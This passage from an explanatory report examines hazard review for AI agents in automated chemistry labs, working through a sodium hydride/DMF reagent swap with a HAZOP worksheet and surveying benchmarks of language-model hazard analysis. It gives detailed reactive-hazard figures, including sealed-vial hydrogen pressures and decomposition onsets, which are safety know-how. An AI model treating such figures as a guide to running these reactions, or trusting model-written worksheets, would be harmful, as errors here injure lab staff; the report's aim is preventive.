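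Applying the 15% tolerance to each load, and not just to the batch total, would have caught this accident. It would not catch every similar one, because small changes multiply. Suppose an agent increases the amount of a reactant by 15% and raises the temperature from 60 °C to 69 °C, which is also 15%. If the reaction doubles in speed for every 10 °C, as many do, the heat output rises by a factor of about:

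1.15 × 2^0.9 ≈ 1.15 × 1.87 ≈ 2.1

This is nearly as large as the increase at Synthron, although neither setting moved by more than 15%. The laboratory should therefore also set triggers on derived quantities, which it calculates from the whole recipe and the equipment. Reasonable ones would be:

- peak heat output above half of the vessel's cooling capacity
- a maximum temperature after cooling failure that comes within a set margin of decomposition, or exceeds the boiling point of the solvent
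- more gas than the vent can release or the vessel can safely hold
- more unreacted material in the vessel at one time than the reviewers assumed
- more of any hazardous substance in the room than the approved amount.

The figure of one half is a judgement that leaves room for errors in the estimate. A proposal that meets any of these conditions should go to level 3, even if every setting is within its range. The calculation will usually show that heat escapes easily from small wells, so the first condition should rarely add work. Dow's *Plan, Evaluate & Execute*, a set of laboratory safety lessons, includes one on calculating how much energy a system could release.

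Synthron could not have applied the heat trigger as written, because it did not know its condenser's capacity and its instruments could not measure how much heat the condenser was removing. But the rule on missing data would then have required a higher level of review. The managers also didn't need a precise figure, because the extra monomer in the first load meant at least 45% more heat, and the plant's usual batch sizes probably left the condenser too little spare capacity to remove it.

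This test has the benefit of hindsight, which makes it easy to choose a trigger that catches a known accident. One case also can't show how many harmless batches the same trigger would have stopped. A laboratory could find out by applying its proposed triggers to the records of an old campaign and counting how many experiments would have needed a review.

### Changes that build up gradually

A rule that compares each experiment with the one before it would miss a series of small steps. If an agent may raise a concentration by up to 10% at a time, eight steps more than double it:

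1.1^8 ≈ 2.14

No single step looks important, and each uneventful run makes the next one seem safer. Synthron's earlier manager increased batch sizes in much the same way. The American Chemical Society warns that when nobody challenges a safeguard that seems to be working, people can become more confident in a mistaken view of the risk.

Each proposal should be compared with the recipe, limits and equipment that the reviewers last examined, not with the previous experiment or the best result so far. Because an optimiser naturally starts from its latest good result, the software should keep a record of this last reviewed state that the agent can read but not change.

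Fixed limits prevent some drift. If the approved range ends at 1 mol/L, the agent can't exceed 1 mol/L through a series of small steps. Drift is more likely where a rule allows a percentage change, or where the limits omit a variable such as stirring speed.

A series of approvals can also let a large change through without a team review. Going from a 0.2-millilitre well to a one-litre flask is a 5,000-fold increase, which takes eight threefold steps. If each level 2 approval became the new starting point, a single chemist could approve all eight. Only a level 3 review should therefore reset the starting point. A level 2 approval would allow that one change, but the software would keep measuring the total change since the last full review. The second threefold step would then bring the scale to nine times the reviewed amount, so it would go to a team. The team could approve several later steps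 at once, perhaps with a heat measurement after each.

Equipment and chemicals can change while the recipe stays the same. At Synthron, for example, fouling in the condenser had made even the standard batch less safe. The board concluded that a clean condenser, together with automatic emergency cooling, would probably have prevented the runaway. Before each campaign, a laboratory can retest how fast a vessel cools and compare the result with the figure used in the hazard review. It should also put an expiry date on chemicals that become more dangerous with age, such as solvents that form peroxides.

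### How broad the triggers should be

Broad triggers catch more hazards but also stop more harmless experiments. The electron microscopy centre at the Molecular Foundry uses a very broad one, requiring a new form for any change in a sample's chemistry or volume. The microscope holds only a few billionths of a litre, but the rule exists because researchers sometimes arrive with up to 100 millilitres of the liquid. This is manageable for people who prepare a few samples, but an agent might change something in every run and need a new form each time.

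Too many reviews create a backlog, which tempts reviewers to approve changes at a glance. A cursory review may be worse than none, because the signature makes the change look safe to everyone who sees it later. Mattox and colleagues find that researchers very often want to go beyond their original limits, so a laboratory should expect the same of an agent.

Narrow triggers, such as a short list of hazardous chemicals, save time but depend on someone having predicted which changes are dangerous. More than half of the 167 accidents in the board's study involved chemicals that the OSHA and EPA process-safety rules did not cover. The lists in those rules were not written for laboratories, but a laboratory's own list could have similar gaps.

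A missed hazard can injure someone, while an unnecessary level 2 review may take only a few minutes of a chemist's time, so it makes sense to have broad triggers for level 2 and narrower ones for level 3. A chemist would quickly check any new substance, but a team would meet only for the more serious conditions in the table, the derived quantities and missing data. If the quick checks pile up, the laboratory can review a group of likely solvents or bases together before the campaign and add the acceptable ones to the approved limits. This gives the agent more freedom without narrowing the trigger for everything else.

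The laboratory can also learn from its own reviews, but it should be careful about relaxing a trigger just because those reviews have found no problems. If 30 reviews in a row find none, the true rate of problems could still be as high as about 10%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. A better reason to relax a trigger is that a chemist can explain why the changes it stops are harmless.

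The triggers may also affect what the agent proposes. If waiting for approval counts against it, an optimiser will tend to favour proposals that need no review, including many just inside a limit. This is acceptable if the limits are sound, since the whole approved range is supposed to be safe. But when reviewers set a limit, they should assume the agent will often operate close to it, and they should not rely on a margin that exists only because people seldom do.

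## Reviewing a reagent swap with HAZOP

Under the triggers, the sodium hydride proposal goes to a team, which needs a method for reviewing it. Paragraph (e)(2) in the eCFR allows several methods, including what-if discussions, checklists and HAZOP. HAZOP suits a recipe that an agent has rewritten because the team examines every step, including those the agent didn't change.

### Dividing the recipe into steps

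According to the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), a HAZOP team states the intention of each part of the process, applies the guide words, and finally decides on any corrective action. In a continuous plant, a part is usually a length of pipe or a vessel. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) explains that a part can also be a step in a sequence. Steps are the natural way to divide a batch recipe.

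Suppose the approved carbonate recipe has six steps:

1. Weigh 10 mmol of base into a 20-millilitre vial.
2. Add 10 millilitres of solvent containing the starting materials.
3. Seal the vial, leaving 10 millilitres of headspace (the gas space above the liquid).
4. Stir and heat to no more than 80 °C.
5. Cool the vial and inject water through the cap to stop the reaction.
6. Take a sample for analysis and send the rest to the waste bottle.

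The agent's proposal replaces the base in step 1 and the solvent in step 2. The other four steps stay the same, so a list of the agent's edits would not include them.

The team should write each intention precisely. If the intention of step 1 is only "add base", any base fulfils it. "Add 0.40 g of a 60% dispersion of sodium hydride in mineral oil to a dry vial under nitrogen" gives the team a grade, an amount, a dry vial and an atmosphere to question.

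The guide words come from the international standard for the method, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). The table applies them to the first two steps.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intention happens | The robot adds no base |
| MORE, LESS | Too much or too little | The robot adds 20 mmol, or 5 mmol |
| AS WELL AS | The intention happens, and so does something else | Water enters with the solvent |
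| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | The solvent goes in without one of the starting materials |
| REVERSE | The opposite happens | Liquid flows from the vial back into the needle |
| OTHER THAN | Something quite different happens | A different solid goes in |
| EARLY, LATE | The timing is wrong | The solvent goes in an hour late |
| BEFORE, AFTER | The order is wrong | The base goes in before the nitrogen flush |

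HAZOP teams combine guide words with properties such as amount, temperature and time to identify possible deviations. For batch work, the University of Idaho's deviations include skipped steps, extra actions, and mixing that is too fast, too slow or absent.

Eleven guide words and six steps give 66 combinations before the team considers separate properties. Many make no sense or have trivial results, so the study leader normally chooses the relevant ones in advance. But the safety consultancy Primatech warns that a team working by rote from a standard set will probably miss important deviations. That warning would apply equally to a worksheet drafted by a language model.

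A HAZOP meeting is mainly for finding problems. The New South Wales Department of Planning advises teams to postpone any solution that isn't obvious, record who will work on it, and continue the study. Chemists may find this difficult, since a discussion of sodium hydride can easily turn into an hour on how best to quench it.

### Who should be on the team

Paragraph (e)(4) requires a team with expertise in engineering and process operations, including someone who knows the method of study. The member who knows the particular process must be an employee, so an agent can't fill that role, however many runs it has logged. The team should still have the agent's proposal and run records.

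Four people seem enough to review a six-step procedure in a vial. In a self-driving laboratory, they might be the chemist responsible for the campaign, the technician who loads and empties the robot, an engineer who knows its pumps and heaters, and a leader trained in HAZOP. The New South Wales guidelines suggest five to eight people for a plant. The first edition of the international standard suggested four to seven, and the second edition removed the numbers.

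The HAZOP leader should not be the person who set up the agent. The New South Wales guidelines recommend a leader who is independent of the operator. *Automation for HAZOP study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024) adds that designers may not be objective enough to see the faults in their own designs. The person who wrote the agent's goal and chose its reagents may likewise miss faults in that setup.

If nobody on the staff has used the new chemistry, the team can bring in someone from a similar process, as the US Department of Energy suggests for new designs in its handbook (DOE, 2004). Here that would be a chemist who has used sodium hydride at this scale. DOE also tells teams to walk through the facility just before the study. For a robot, this could mean watching it run the recipe with water in place of the chemicals. The team would then see the needle pierce the sealed cap in step 5, a detail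 that the written recipe might leave out.

### The hydrogen in a sealed vial

Sodium hydride works by taking a hydrogen ion from the starting material, which chemists call deprotonation. The hydride combines with that ion to form hydrogen gas, so 10 mmol of sodium hydride gives 10 mmol of hydrogen when it has all reacted. At room temperature and pressure this occupies about 0.24 litres, or 24 times the headspace in the vial. The added pressure follows from the gas law:

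pressure = amount of gas × gas constant × temperature ÷ volume

0.010 mol × 0.0831 L bar/(mol K) × 298 K ÷ 0.010 L ≈ 25 bar

This is roughly ten times the pressure in a car tyre, and an ordinary screw-cap vial has no pressure rating. At 80 °C, the same hydrogen would exert about 29 bar. The actual pressure would be a little lower because some hydrogen dissolves and the cap may leak, but a laboratory should not rely on a leak as a safeguard.

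A sealed vial was a sensible choice for the carbonate recipe because potassium carbonate can take up the hydrogen ion without releasing gas, and the cap kept the solvent from evaporating.

Each mmol of hydride adds about 2.5 bar of pressure in this headspace. If the laboratory's vials could safely hold 2 bar of added pressure, the limit would be about 0.8 mmol. An agent that tested the swap at 0.5 mmol would see no trouble and might then propose 10 mmol as a routine scale-up.

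### When sodium hydride and DMF start to decompose

The solvent is a separate danger because sodium hydride can decompose DMF. Chemists often choose DMF because the hydride is a salt, their starting materials are greasy, and few solvents work for both (C&EN, *Chemists continue to forget safety concerns about sodium hydride*, 2019).

*Potential Explosion Hazards with Using DMSO and DMF in Chemical Reactions* (Yang, 2020) presents measurements from the agricultural chemicals company Corteva. The chemists used an accelerating rate calorimeter, which warms a sample in small steps and checks for self-heating after each one. Once self-heating begins, it keeps the surroundings at the sample's temperature so that little heat escapes.

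| | 9.5% sodium hydride in DMF | 24.6% sodium hydride in DMF |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 4.1 g | 3.4 g |
| Self-heating begins | 76.1 °C | 39.8 °C |
| Fastest self-heating | 7.2 °C per minute | 635 °C per minute |
| Heat released | 528 J/g | More than 602 J/g |

(Both samples also contained the mineral oil from the dispersion.)

With 2.6 times as much hydride, self-heating began 36 °C lower and its peak rate was almost 90 times as high. The container absorbed about half of the heat in these tests. If it had absorbed none, the weaker mixture would have warmed by about 263 °C (528 J/g divided by its heat capacity of 2.01 J/(g K)). The decomposition also produced hydrogen, carbon monoxide, methane and other gases, which would add to the 25 bar.

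The approved limit of 80 °C is therefore above the temperature where the weaker mixture started to heat itself. The agent's vial would be more dilute than either sample, with 0.24 g of hydride in nearly 10 g of mixture, or about 2.4%. Decomposition would probably start at a higher temperature and be slower, but neither test used a mixture this dilute. If the stirrer stopped, the solid would settle into a layer much richer in hydride than the mixture as a whole.

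Heat from the intended reaction could start the decomposition, since it could warm a mixture like the earlier 1 mol/L example from 25 °C to about 80 °C.

Chemists have used this mixture for decades, usually without accident, but many published procedures add the hydride in the cold and let the gas escape. Their record is therefore little evidence that a warm, sealed vial is safe. The agent's 10-millilitre reaction is also large enough for the results in the table to matter, because the samples tested were smaller.

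Switching to a similar solvent may not help. Yang reports much the same behaviour in dimethylacetamide, a close relative of DMF. In DMSO, a mixture with 9.7% hydride began its main self-heating at 56.8 °C and, according to Sheng and Yang, detonated at around 90 °C, bursting a test cell built to withstand about 1,000 bar. Potassium carbonate in DMSO showed no significant decomposition until 257 °C. That test used a different kind of instrument, which may explain part of the 200 °C difference, but probably not most of it.

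### The completed worksheet

The table shows what a HAZOP worksheet for the agent's proposal might contain. The first row treats the swap as a deviation from the approved recipe. The other rows list deviations from the new recipe, which the team also has to study because even a correctly chosen reagent can be added incorrectly.

| Deviation and step | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
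|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTHER THAN the approved base (1) | The agent replaces carbonate with hydride | About 25 bar of hydrogen, and the vial may burst | None | Do not use a sealed vial |
| MORE hydride (1) | Someone loads 95% powder in place of the 60% dispersion | 0.40 g now contains 16 mmol, enough for 39 bar | The label on the jar | Make the software check the grade |
| AS WELL AS solvent, water (2) | The solvent has absorbed moisture | Early gas and heat, and less base for the reaction | None | Test the water content before the run |
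| NO stirring (4) | The stirrer jams | Hydride settles, then reacts quickly when stirring resumes | None | Detect the failure and block an automatic restart |
| MORE heat (4) | The heater sticks on, or the old limit stays in force | The solvent may decompose | An 80 °C limit set for carbonate | Set a new limit and fit a separate cut-out |
| LATE reaction (4) | The hydride reacts slowly while cold | Most of the gas appears at once on heating | None | Feed one reactant slowly and measure the gas |
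| REVERSE flow (5) | The needle pierces a pressurised vial | Corrosive liquid shoots back into the needle and pump | None | Release the pressure and confirm it before piercing |
| MORE water per second (5) | The robot quenches at its usual speed | Leftover hydride releases hydrogen and heat, and may start a fire | None for hydride | Cool the mixture and quench slowly under nitrogen |
| OTHER THAN fully quenched waste (6) | A lump of hydride survives the quench | Hydrogen builds up in a closed waste bottle | None | Use a separate, vented bottle |

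Most entries in the safeguards column are "None" because the laboratory chose its safeguards for a reaction that makes no gas. The cap and the 80 °C limit were reasonable for carbonate, but the cap now traps hydrogen and the limit is too high.

In the moisture row, the deviation is wet solvent, which releases some of the hydrogen earlier and uses up base. It doesn't increase the total hydrogen, because each mole of hydride gives one mole of hydrogen whether it reacts with the starting material, moisture or the quench water. Ten millilitres of DMF with 0.1% water contains about 0.5 mmol of water, which would consume 5% of the hydride. With 1% water, the loss would be about half. The yield would fall, and an agent without data on the water might request more hydride. The worksheet should therefore call for a water test and a firm upper limit on hydride.

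Stanford University's *Potassium Hydride and Sodium Hydride* warns that sodium hydride causes severe burns on contact with skin or eyes, so the quench rows matter most to the staff. The oil that helps protect the hydride from moist air does not stop it from reacting with the quench water.

A what-if discussion, which is simpler, might have been enough to reject this proposal, because someone would only have to ask what gas the new base gives off. Going through the steps is useful for finding less obvious problems, such as liquid shooting back up the needle, that would remain after a chemist had corrected the obvious one.

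### Reject, replace or redesign

The team should reject the proposal as written. It can then look for a version it could approve, treating the hydrogen and the solvent decomposition as separate problems. The table compares the options.

| Option | Added pressure from hydrogen | Decomposition between hydride and solvent |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium hydride in DMF, sealed vial | About 25 bar | Possible |
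| Sodium hydride in THF, sealed vial | About 25 bar | Avoided |
| Sodium hydride in DMF, vented flask | Little, while the vent is clear | Possible |
| Sodium hydride in THF, vented flask | Little, while the vent is clear | Avoided |
| Caesium carbonate in acetonitrile, sealed vial | None | Avoided |

A chemist who knew about DMF might change the solvent to THF and look no further, but the second row shows that the vial would still contain gas at 25 bar. The laboratory therefore needs a trigger for more gas than the vessel can hold.

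Another base is usually the easiest solution. Caesium carbonate dissolves better in organic solvents than potassium carbonate and often works better as a base. It gives off no hydrogen, and the approved solvent can stay. One chemist could probably review that change. But the quench must remain water, because acid could release up to 10 mmol of carbon dioxide from 10 mmol of carbonate, which would raise the pressure nearly as much as the hydrogen would have.

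If only sodium hydride will work, the laboratory has to change the vessel and the method of addition. The robot could suspend the hydride in THF in a vented flask under a slow stream of nitrogen and feed in the starting material over an hour. If the reaction keeps up with the feed, hydrogen comes off at about 4 millilitres per minute, so a gas meter should show about 120 millilitres of hydrogen by the halfway point. Much less would mean that unreacted material was building up, and the software should stop the feed. Once mixed into the air of a closed 1,000-litre cabinet, the full 0.24 litres would make up only 0.024%, far below the 4% at which hydrogen can burn, but the gas at the vent could still ignite.

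The redesign is a new recipe, so the team has to go through the guide words again. NO flow through the vent could mean that splashed solid had blocked it, which would turn the flask back into a sealed vessel. REVERSE flow could occur as the flask cools and draws in moist air. MORE heat has a different limit, because THF boils at 66 °C. Stopping the feed helps with a blocked vent, but keeping the air out requires a steady supply of nitrogen. Once the team has dealt with these points, it can approve the recipe for this flask and this amount only.

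Paragraph (e)(5) requires employers to resolve a team's recommendations promptly, document what they did and keep a written schedule. An automated laboratory can be stricter by keeping the new recipe out of the approved limits until someone has closed every action. Otherwise the agent might start using sodium hydride before the gas meter arrives.

### How much of the study to reopen

A laboratory can't repeat the whole study for every change, and usually it doesn't need to. If the agent proposes a stirring speed just outside the approved range, the team can start with step 4 and trace the effects forward. Faster stirring might splash solid onto the cap, but it would not normally affect the quench or the waste, so those parts of the study would still be valid.

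The team has to apply the same approach to all six steps of the recipe, even though the agent changed only two. Sodium hydride changes the weighing, needs drier solvent, makes the sealed cap dangerous, lowers the safe temperature, and complicates the quench and the waste. Even the sample in step 6 could react with water in the analytical solvent if the quench was incomplete.

According to the 2016 edition of the international standard, as quoted by Primatech, a study of a proposed change should consider the whole system and not just the altered part. Under the standard, teams should also re-examine a completed part, if necessary, when another part changes. In the redesign, for example, the vent solves the pressure problem in step 4 but lets air reach the flask in step 5, so the team should go back to the quench.

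Sometimes the old study is no longer a sound basis for the review. *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023), from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), distinguishes updating a study from redoing it and allows a mix of the two. The choice depends on whether the requirements have changed significantly, whether the earlier study was deficient, and whether there have been too many changes or operating experience has revealed something significant. A laboratory could use the same criteria. It should redo the study if, for instance, the original team never considered the quench or a vial burst during a run that the study had judged safe.

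Copying a study from another robot is risky too. *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, argues that supposedly identical units diverge after installation because people operate them differently. Two robots of the same model might have different waste bottles, ventilation or maintenance routines.

A change review covers one proposal, while the five-year revalidation in paragraph (e)(6) checks that the whole study still matches the current process, including changes that seemed unimportant on their own. Suppose one reviewer lets the agent fill vials to 15 millilitres, which is harmless with carbonate. Months later, another approves a reagent that gives off 1 mmol of gas, using the old headspace of 10 millilitres to calculate an added pressure of 2.5 bar. The real headspace is now 5 millilitres, so the added pressure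 is 5 bar. Each approval looks correct by itself, and someone would have to read the two together to find the error.

The IChemE Safety Centre describes a method called a Delta HAZOP for finding such gradual changes. Instead of repeating the guide words, the team examines what has changed since the last study, including process trends, near misses, and how often operators intervened or a safety system acted. The method requires at least one good earlier study based on operating experience, and it is unsuitable after a significant incident. Most laboratories would therefore need a full HAZOP first. According to the guidance, repeated HAZOPs on the same unit also find fewer significant problems after two or three cycles. This may be because the unit has become safer, or because the team looks in the same places each time.

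A laboratory with an agent would have to revalidate much more often than every five years. It could do so before reusing a recipe in a new campaign and after a set number of approved changes, perhaps ten. It would review the records of approved changes, runs that the software stopped, and every time a technician had to step in.

### What HAZOP can miss

HAZOP can't supply chemistry that the team doesn't know. If nobody had heard of the problem with DMF, the guide word MORE would still lead the team to discuss overheating. Someone might point out that DMF boils at 153 °C and wrongly conclude that 80 °C leaves a wide margin, and the worksheet would still look complete.

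The team therefore needs to look for reactions between the chemicals before the meeting. DOE treats this search as a separate task. For the agent's proposal, someone would check each pair of substances in the vial, the quench and the waste against the published literature. This works for sodium hydride because the warnings are already published. A combination new to the literature would have no such warnings, so the laboratory would need to run a heat test or use a quantity small enough for the vessel to contain the worst case.

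HAZOP is also weak at identifying combinations of failures. Elhosary and Moselhi list this among its limitations, along with hazards that don't fit any guide word. In the redesigned recipe, a blocked vent is tolerable if a pressure sensor stops the feed, but the flask can burst if the sensor has also failed. A team that reviews one deviation at a time may rate each failure as safe because it assumes the other safeguard works.

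Checking every pair of deviations would take too long, as even 66 deviations make 2,145 pairs. The team can more practically look for single causes that would disable several safeguards at once. A power cut could stop the stirrer, the ventilation and the gas meter, and a software crash could disable every safeguard that depends on the software. The laboratory can then make at least one safeguard independent of these causes, for example by using a mechanical relief valve. For the few most serious outcomes, the team can use fault tree analysis, which the OSHA rule also accepts. In this method, the team starts with the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

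A study also tends to miss anything left out of its process description. The six-step recipe omits a technician refilling the solvent bottle, a needle wash between runs and another experiment in the same cabinet. The 2016 standard suggests finishing with a common-sense check against a list of such matters, including access and maintenance.

Periodic HAZOP studies have difficulty keeping up as plant equipment ages and operations change, according to *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026). The team should therefore record the assumptions behind each judgement, such as "headspace at least 10 millilitres" or "stirrer working", in a form that software can check before every run.

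## How well software can do the review

When a HAZOP team records an assumption such as "headspace at least 10 millilitres", software can check it before every run. Other parts of a review are harder to automate. A review can be divided into three jobs. Fixed checks compare a proposal with the approved limits, look up pairs of chemicals in a table, and calculate gas and heat. Prediction means estimating how a mixture will behave when nobody has recorded its behaviour. Open-ended hazard finding means asking what else could go wrong, as a HAZOP team does.

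Software does the first job well if its data are correct. The evidence on the other two jobs is weaker, and hardly any of it concerns reagent changes.

### Fixed checks

Simple rules would be enough to stop the sodium hydride proposal. Software would find that the base and the solvent are both outside the approved limits. It could also repeat the HAZOP team's pressure calculation and compare the result with the vial's rating. These checks need no AI and give the same answer every time.

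In a talk to the American Chemical Society, NextMove Software (2015) listed several ways to flag a hazardous reaction automatically, including searching for particular patterns of atoms, matching incompatible classes of chemical, recognising reactions that give off hydrogen, and setting thresholds for properties such as boiling point.

A laboratory can start checking for incompatible chemicals with the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a free program that NOAA and EPA first developed with CCPS. OSHA's *Chemical Reactivity Hazards* lists it as a resource for evaluating reactive hazards. According to AIChE's *Using the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet*, the program assigns each chemical to one or more of 68 reactive groups, such as strong bases or ethers, whose members have similar structures and typically react in similar ways. For every pair of chemicals that a user adds to a virtual mixture, the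 program looks up how members of their groups are likely to react. NOAA's online database, CAMEO Chemicals, also has 68 groups, according to NOAA's *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets*.

Grouping keeps the table to a manageable size. Six thousand chemicals make about 18 million pairs, but 68 groups make only 2,278.

The Chemical Reactivity Worksheet returns standard hazard statements for each pair of chemicals and lists the gases the pair might produce. For example, for nitric acid and sodium hydrosulfide solution, it lists pressurisation as a hazard and hydrogen sulfide and nitrogen oxides as possible gases (AIChE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet*). A laboratory could use the list of gases to decide when to run its own pressure calculation. The laboratory should also include water in every mixture it checks in the program, because the quench and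 the waste bottle usually contain water even if the recipe doesn't.

An agent's reaction may well produce a compound that is not in the database. A chemist can add the compound and assign it to groups, but a wrong assignment would make all the predictions for that compound unreliable.

The checks also have to address the right hazard. *ChemCrow* (2023) describes an early chemistry agent with a tool that compared a chemical's registry number with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stopped the agent if it found a match. Sodium hydride and DMF are ordinary reagents, so they would pass. A second tool used a language model to summarise public safety data, one molecule at a time. Its summary for sodium hydride would probably mention that it reacts with water, but could easily leave out how it behaves in a particular solvent.

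Finally, the agent must not be able to bypass the checks. Liu and colleagues' system checks each request first in the agent's software, then in the laboratory's server, then in the service that controls the instrument, and again just after submission. The agent can only propose an action, and the laboratory's services decide whether to carry it out. A laboratory could add chemical checks to a sequence like this. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a design that rejects hazardous combinations of reagents in a simulation before the real run. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) describes another that would keep monitoring during the run and abort it if the safety margin became too small, but its hardware and safety tests have not yet been done.

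### What a table of pairs leaves out

The worksheet considers only two chemicals at a time. AIChE gives the example of glycerin, nitric acid and sulfuric acid. Glycerin and nitric acid react very little on their own, but with sulfuric acid they form nitroglycerin, a powerful explosive. The program checks the three pairs separately, so it does not predict this reaction. NOAA says the program also does not predict catalytic interactions, so a reaction may be more violent than the worksheet indicates.

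AIChE adds that reactions among three or more chemicals are relatively uncommon in nature, apart from catalysed ones. This is little reassurance for a synthesis laboratory, where an agent will often choose a catalyst to speed up the reaction between two other chemicals.

A prediction based only on reactive groups also leaves out the amounts and the vessel. It would be the same for 0.5 mmol of sodium hydride in an open flask as for 10 mmol in a sealed vial, although only the vial might burst. The laboratory still has to calculate how much gas and heat the reaction could release.

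False alarms are also a problem. The worksheet is meant to predict the dangers of accidental mixing, but chemists mix reactive chemicals on purpose, so it will flag many intended reactions simply because they give off heat. Blocking every flagged pair would stop much of the laboratory's normal work. The software could instead record the pairs that reviewers have already accepted, along with the amounts and conditions, and raise an alarm only for new ones.

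AIChE considers the prediction "No known hazardous reaction" accurate for a pair of chemicals, but tells users to also read the chemical datasheets, the mixture report and the compatibility chart. Software that read only the one-line result would miss most of that information. Chemical Processing's *Evaluate reactivity with limited resources* warns that safety data sheets are often incomplete, so the supplier's sheet may not fill the gap.

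AIChE gives March 2016 as the release date of the latest version, 4.0.0. Before relying on this or any other table, a laboratory should check what it predicts for a few mixtures its chemists already know are dangerous, including sodium hydride in DMF, because a rule for a whole chemical group may not reflect how one member behaves.

### Predicting hazards that nobody has recorded

For an unfamiliar mixture, the software would have to predict what forms, how fast, and how much heat and gas the reaction releases. Language models do not yet seem reliable even at predicting what forms. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tested them on basic questions about small molecules, on predicting the outcome of reactions and on choosing catalysts. The strongest models did reasonably well on the basic questions, but their success did not carry over cleanly to the tasks that matter for synthesis. The models had no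 access to a laboratory or to results from earlier runs, so an agent that could test its ideas might do better. However, experiments are a poor way to discover hazards such as a bursting vial, because the experiment itself could cause harm.

In the same benchmark, models' refusals to help with dangerous chemistry did not depend on the chemical risk alone. A laboratory should therefore not assume that a procedure is safe because a model did not refuse to write it.

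Models can also miss a danger that comes from several moderate changes at once. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models 60 scenarios with sensor readings. The models were almost always right when a single reading exceeded its limit, but they consistently gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high and each was still below its limit. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

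The earlier example of raising the temperature and the concentration together has the same pattern, but a formula gives the answer in that case. When a hazard can be calculated with a known formula, the laboratory should use the formula instead of a language model.

When there are no data on a mixture or on any closely related one, neither a table nor a model can replace a heat test or a very small first run.

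### Worksheets that only look right

Several groups have asked language models to write a whole HAZOP worksheet. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini the same standard prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's pipes, vessels, valves and sensors. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with one that experts had prepared.

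All four models' drafts scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios in them were valid. The similarity score was an F1, which combines how much of the draft matches the experts' worksheet with how much of the experts' worksheet appears in the draft. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but only about 13 of them would be valid even at the top rate of 37%.

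A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an expert writes "stirrer stops, hydride settles, pressure rises when stirring resumes", and a model writes the same sentence with "falls" in place of "rises". Eight of the nine words match, so an F1 score based on matching words would be 89%, even though the scenario is wrong. Measures that compare meanings can also give a high score to a sentence with one crucial error. HAZOP worksheets are especially prone to this because they repeat the same guide words, equipment names and stock phrases. A model can also lose points for finding a real hazard that the experts missed.

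The share of valid scenarios doesn't measure how many real hazards the models missed. A worksheet with three scenarios, all valid, would score 100% even if it omitted the most important hazard.

Lee and colleagues also found that the safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures. For the redesigned sodium hydride recipe, a procedural safeguard might be "check that the vent is clear". This is reasonable advice for a staffed plant but, unlike a relief valve, it offers no protection in a laboratory left unattended overnight.

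These results come from one diagram and from older models such as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Current models would probably write more valid scenarios, but the problem with similarity scores would remain. A high score for a newer model would not by itself show that its worksheets were any safer.

Llama's drafts cost about one US cent per worksheet. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe a workflow at the Technical University of Denmark that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They had few industrial worksheets to compare these with, so they relied on comparisons between workflows and on experts' opinions. The 20-minute figure therefore measures only how fast the workflow writes, not how many of the rows are right. If an engineer spent two minutes checking each row, 200 rows would take almost seven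 hours.

*AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a study for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, examined whether better prompts could help, using a portable water-production system as the case. The researchers split the task into several prompts, supplied worked examples and asked the model to reason in steps. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers present the model as an aid in the early stages of hazard identification and say caution is still needed. A water system also has much less reactive chemistry to get wrong than a synthesis.

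Few commercial HAZOP tools used AI by 2024. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) reviewed 18 products. Ten were mainly templates for recording a study, six added libraries of common causes and deviations, and only two used AI. Only one of those two, SALUS HAZOP AI, used a language model. Its users complained of invented content and poor accuracy, and it became less accurate the more a process differed from the examples provided. This is a serious weakness for reviewing an agent's proposals, because the chemistry that most needs review is the least like those examples.

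### Tests of newer models

There seems to be no published test of whether a language model can find the hazards in a reagent swap. Two benchmarks from 2026 come closest, one because it used recent models and the other because it was set in a laboratory.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on hazard analyses from the car industry. In every case, a car in a particular traffic situation produced drive force or torque when it shouldn't have. The model had to describe the hazardous event and say who was at risk. It then had to rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily people could control it. A fixed table in the car-safety standard turns those ratings into a safety level.

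Most models were very good at naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, for describing the chain of events leading to the hazard. The best score for the safety level was 0.261, on a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. A common error was leaving out a detail of the situation that the hazard depended on.

The models wrongly rated 14.9% of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none. This rose to 41.0% when they were asked to write out their reasoning, so a careful-looking explanation does not make a low risk rating more trustworthy.

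*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, with pictures from a robot's cameras. It uses multiple-choice questions about safety and more open questions in which the model has to identify the hazards and plan safe actions.

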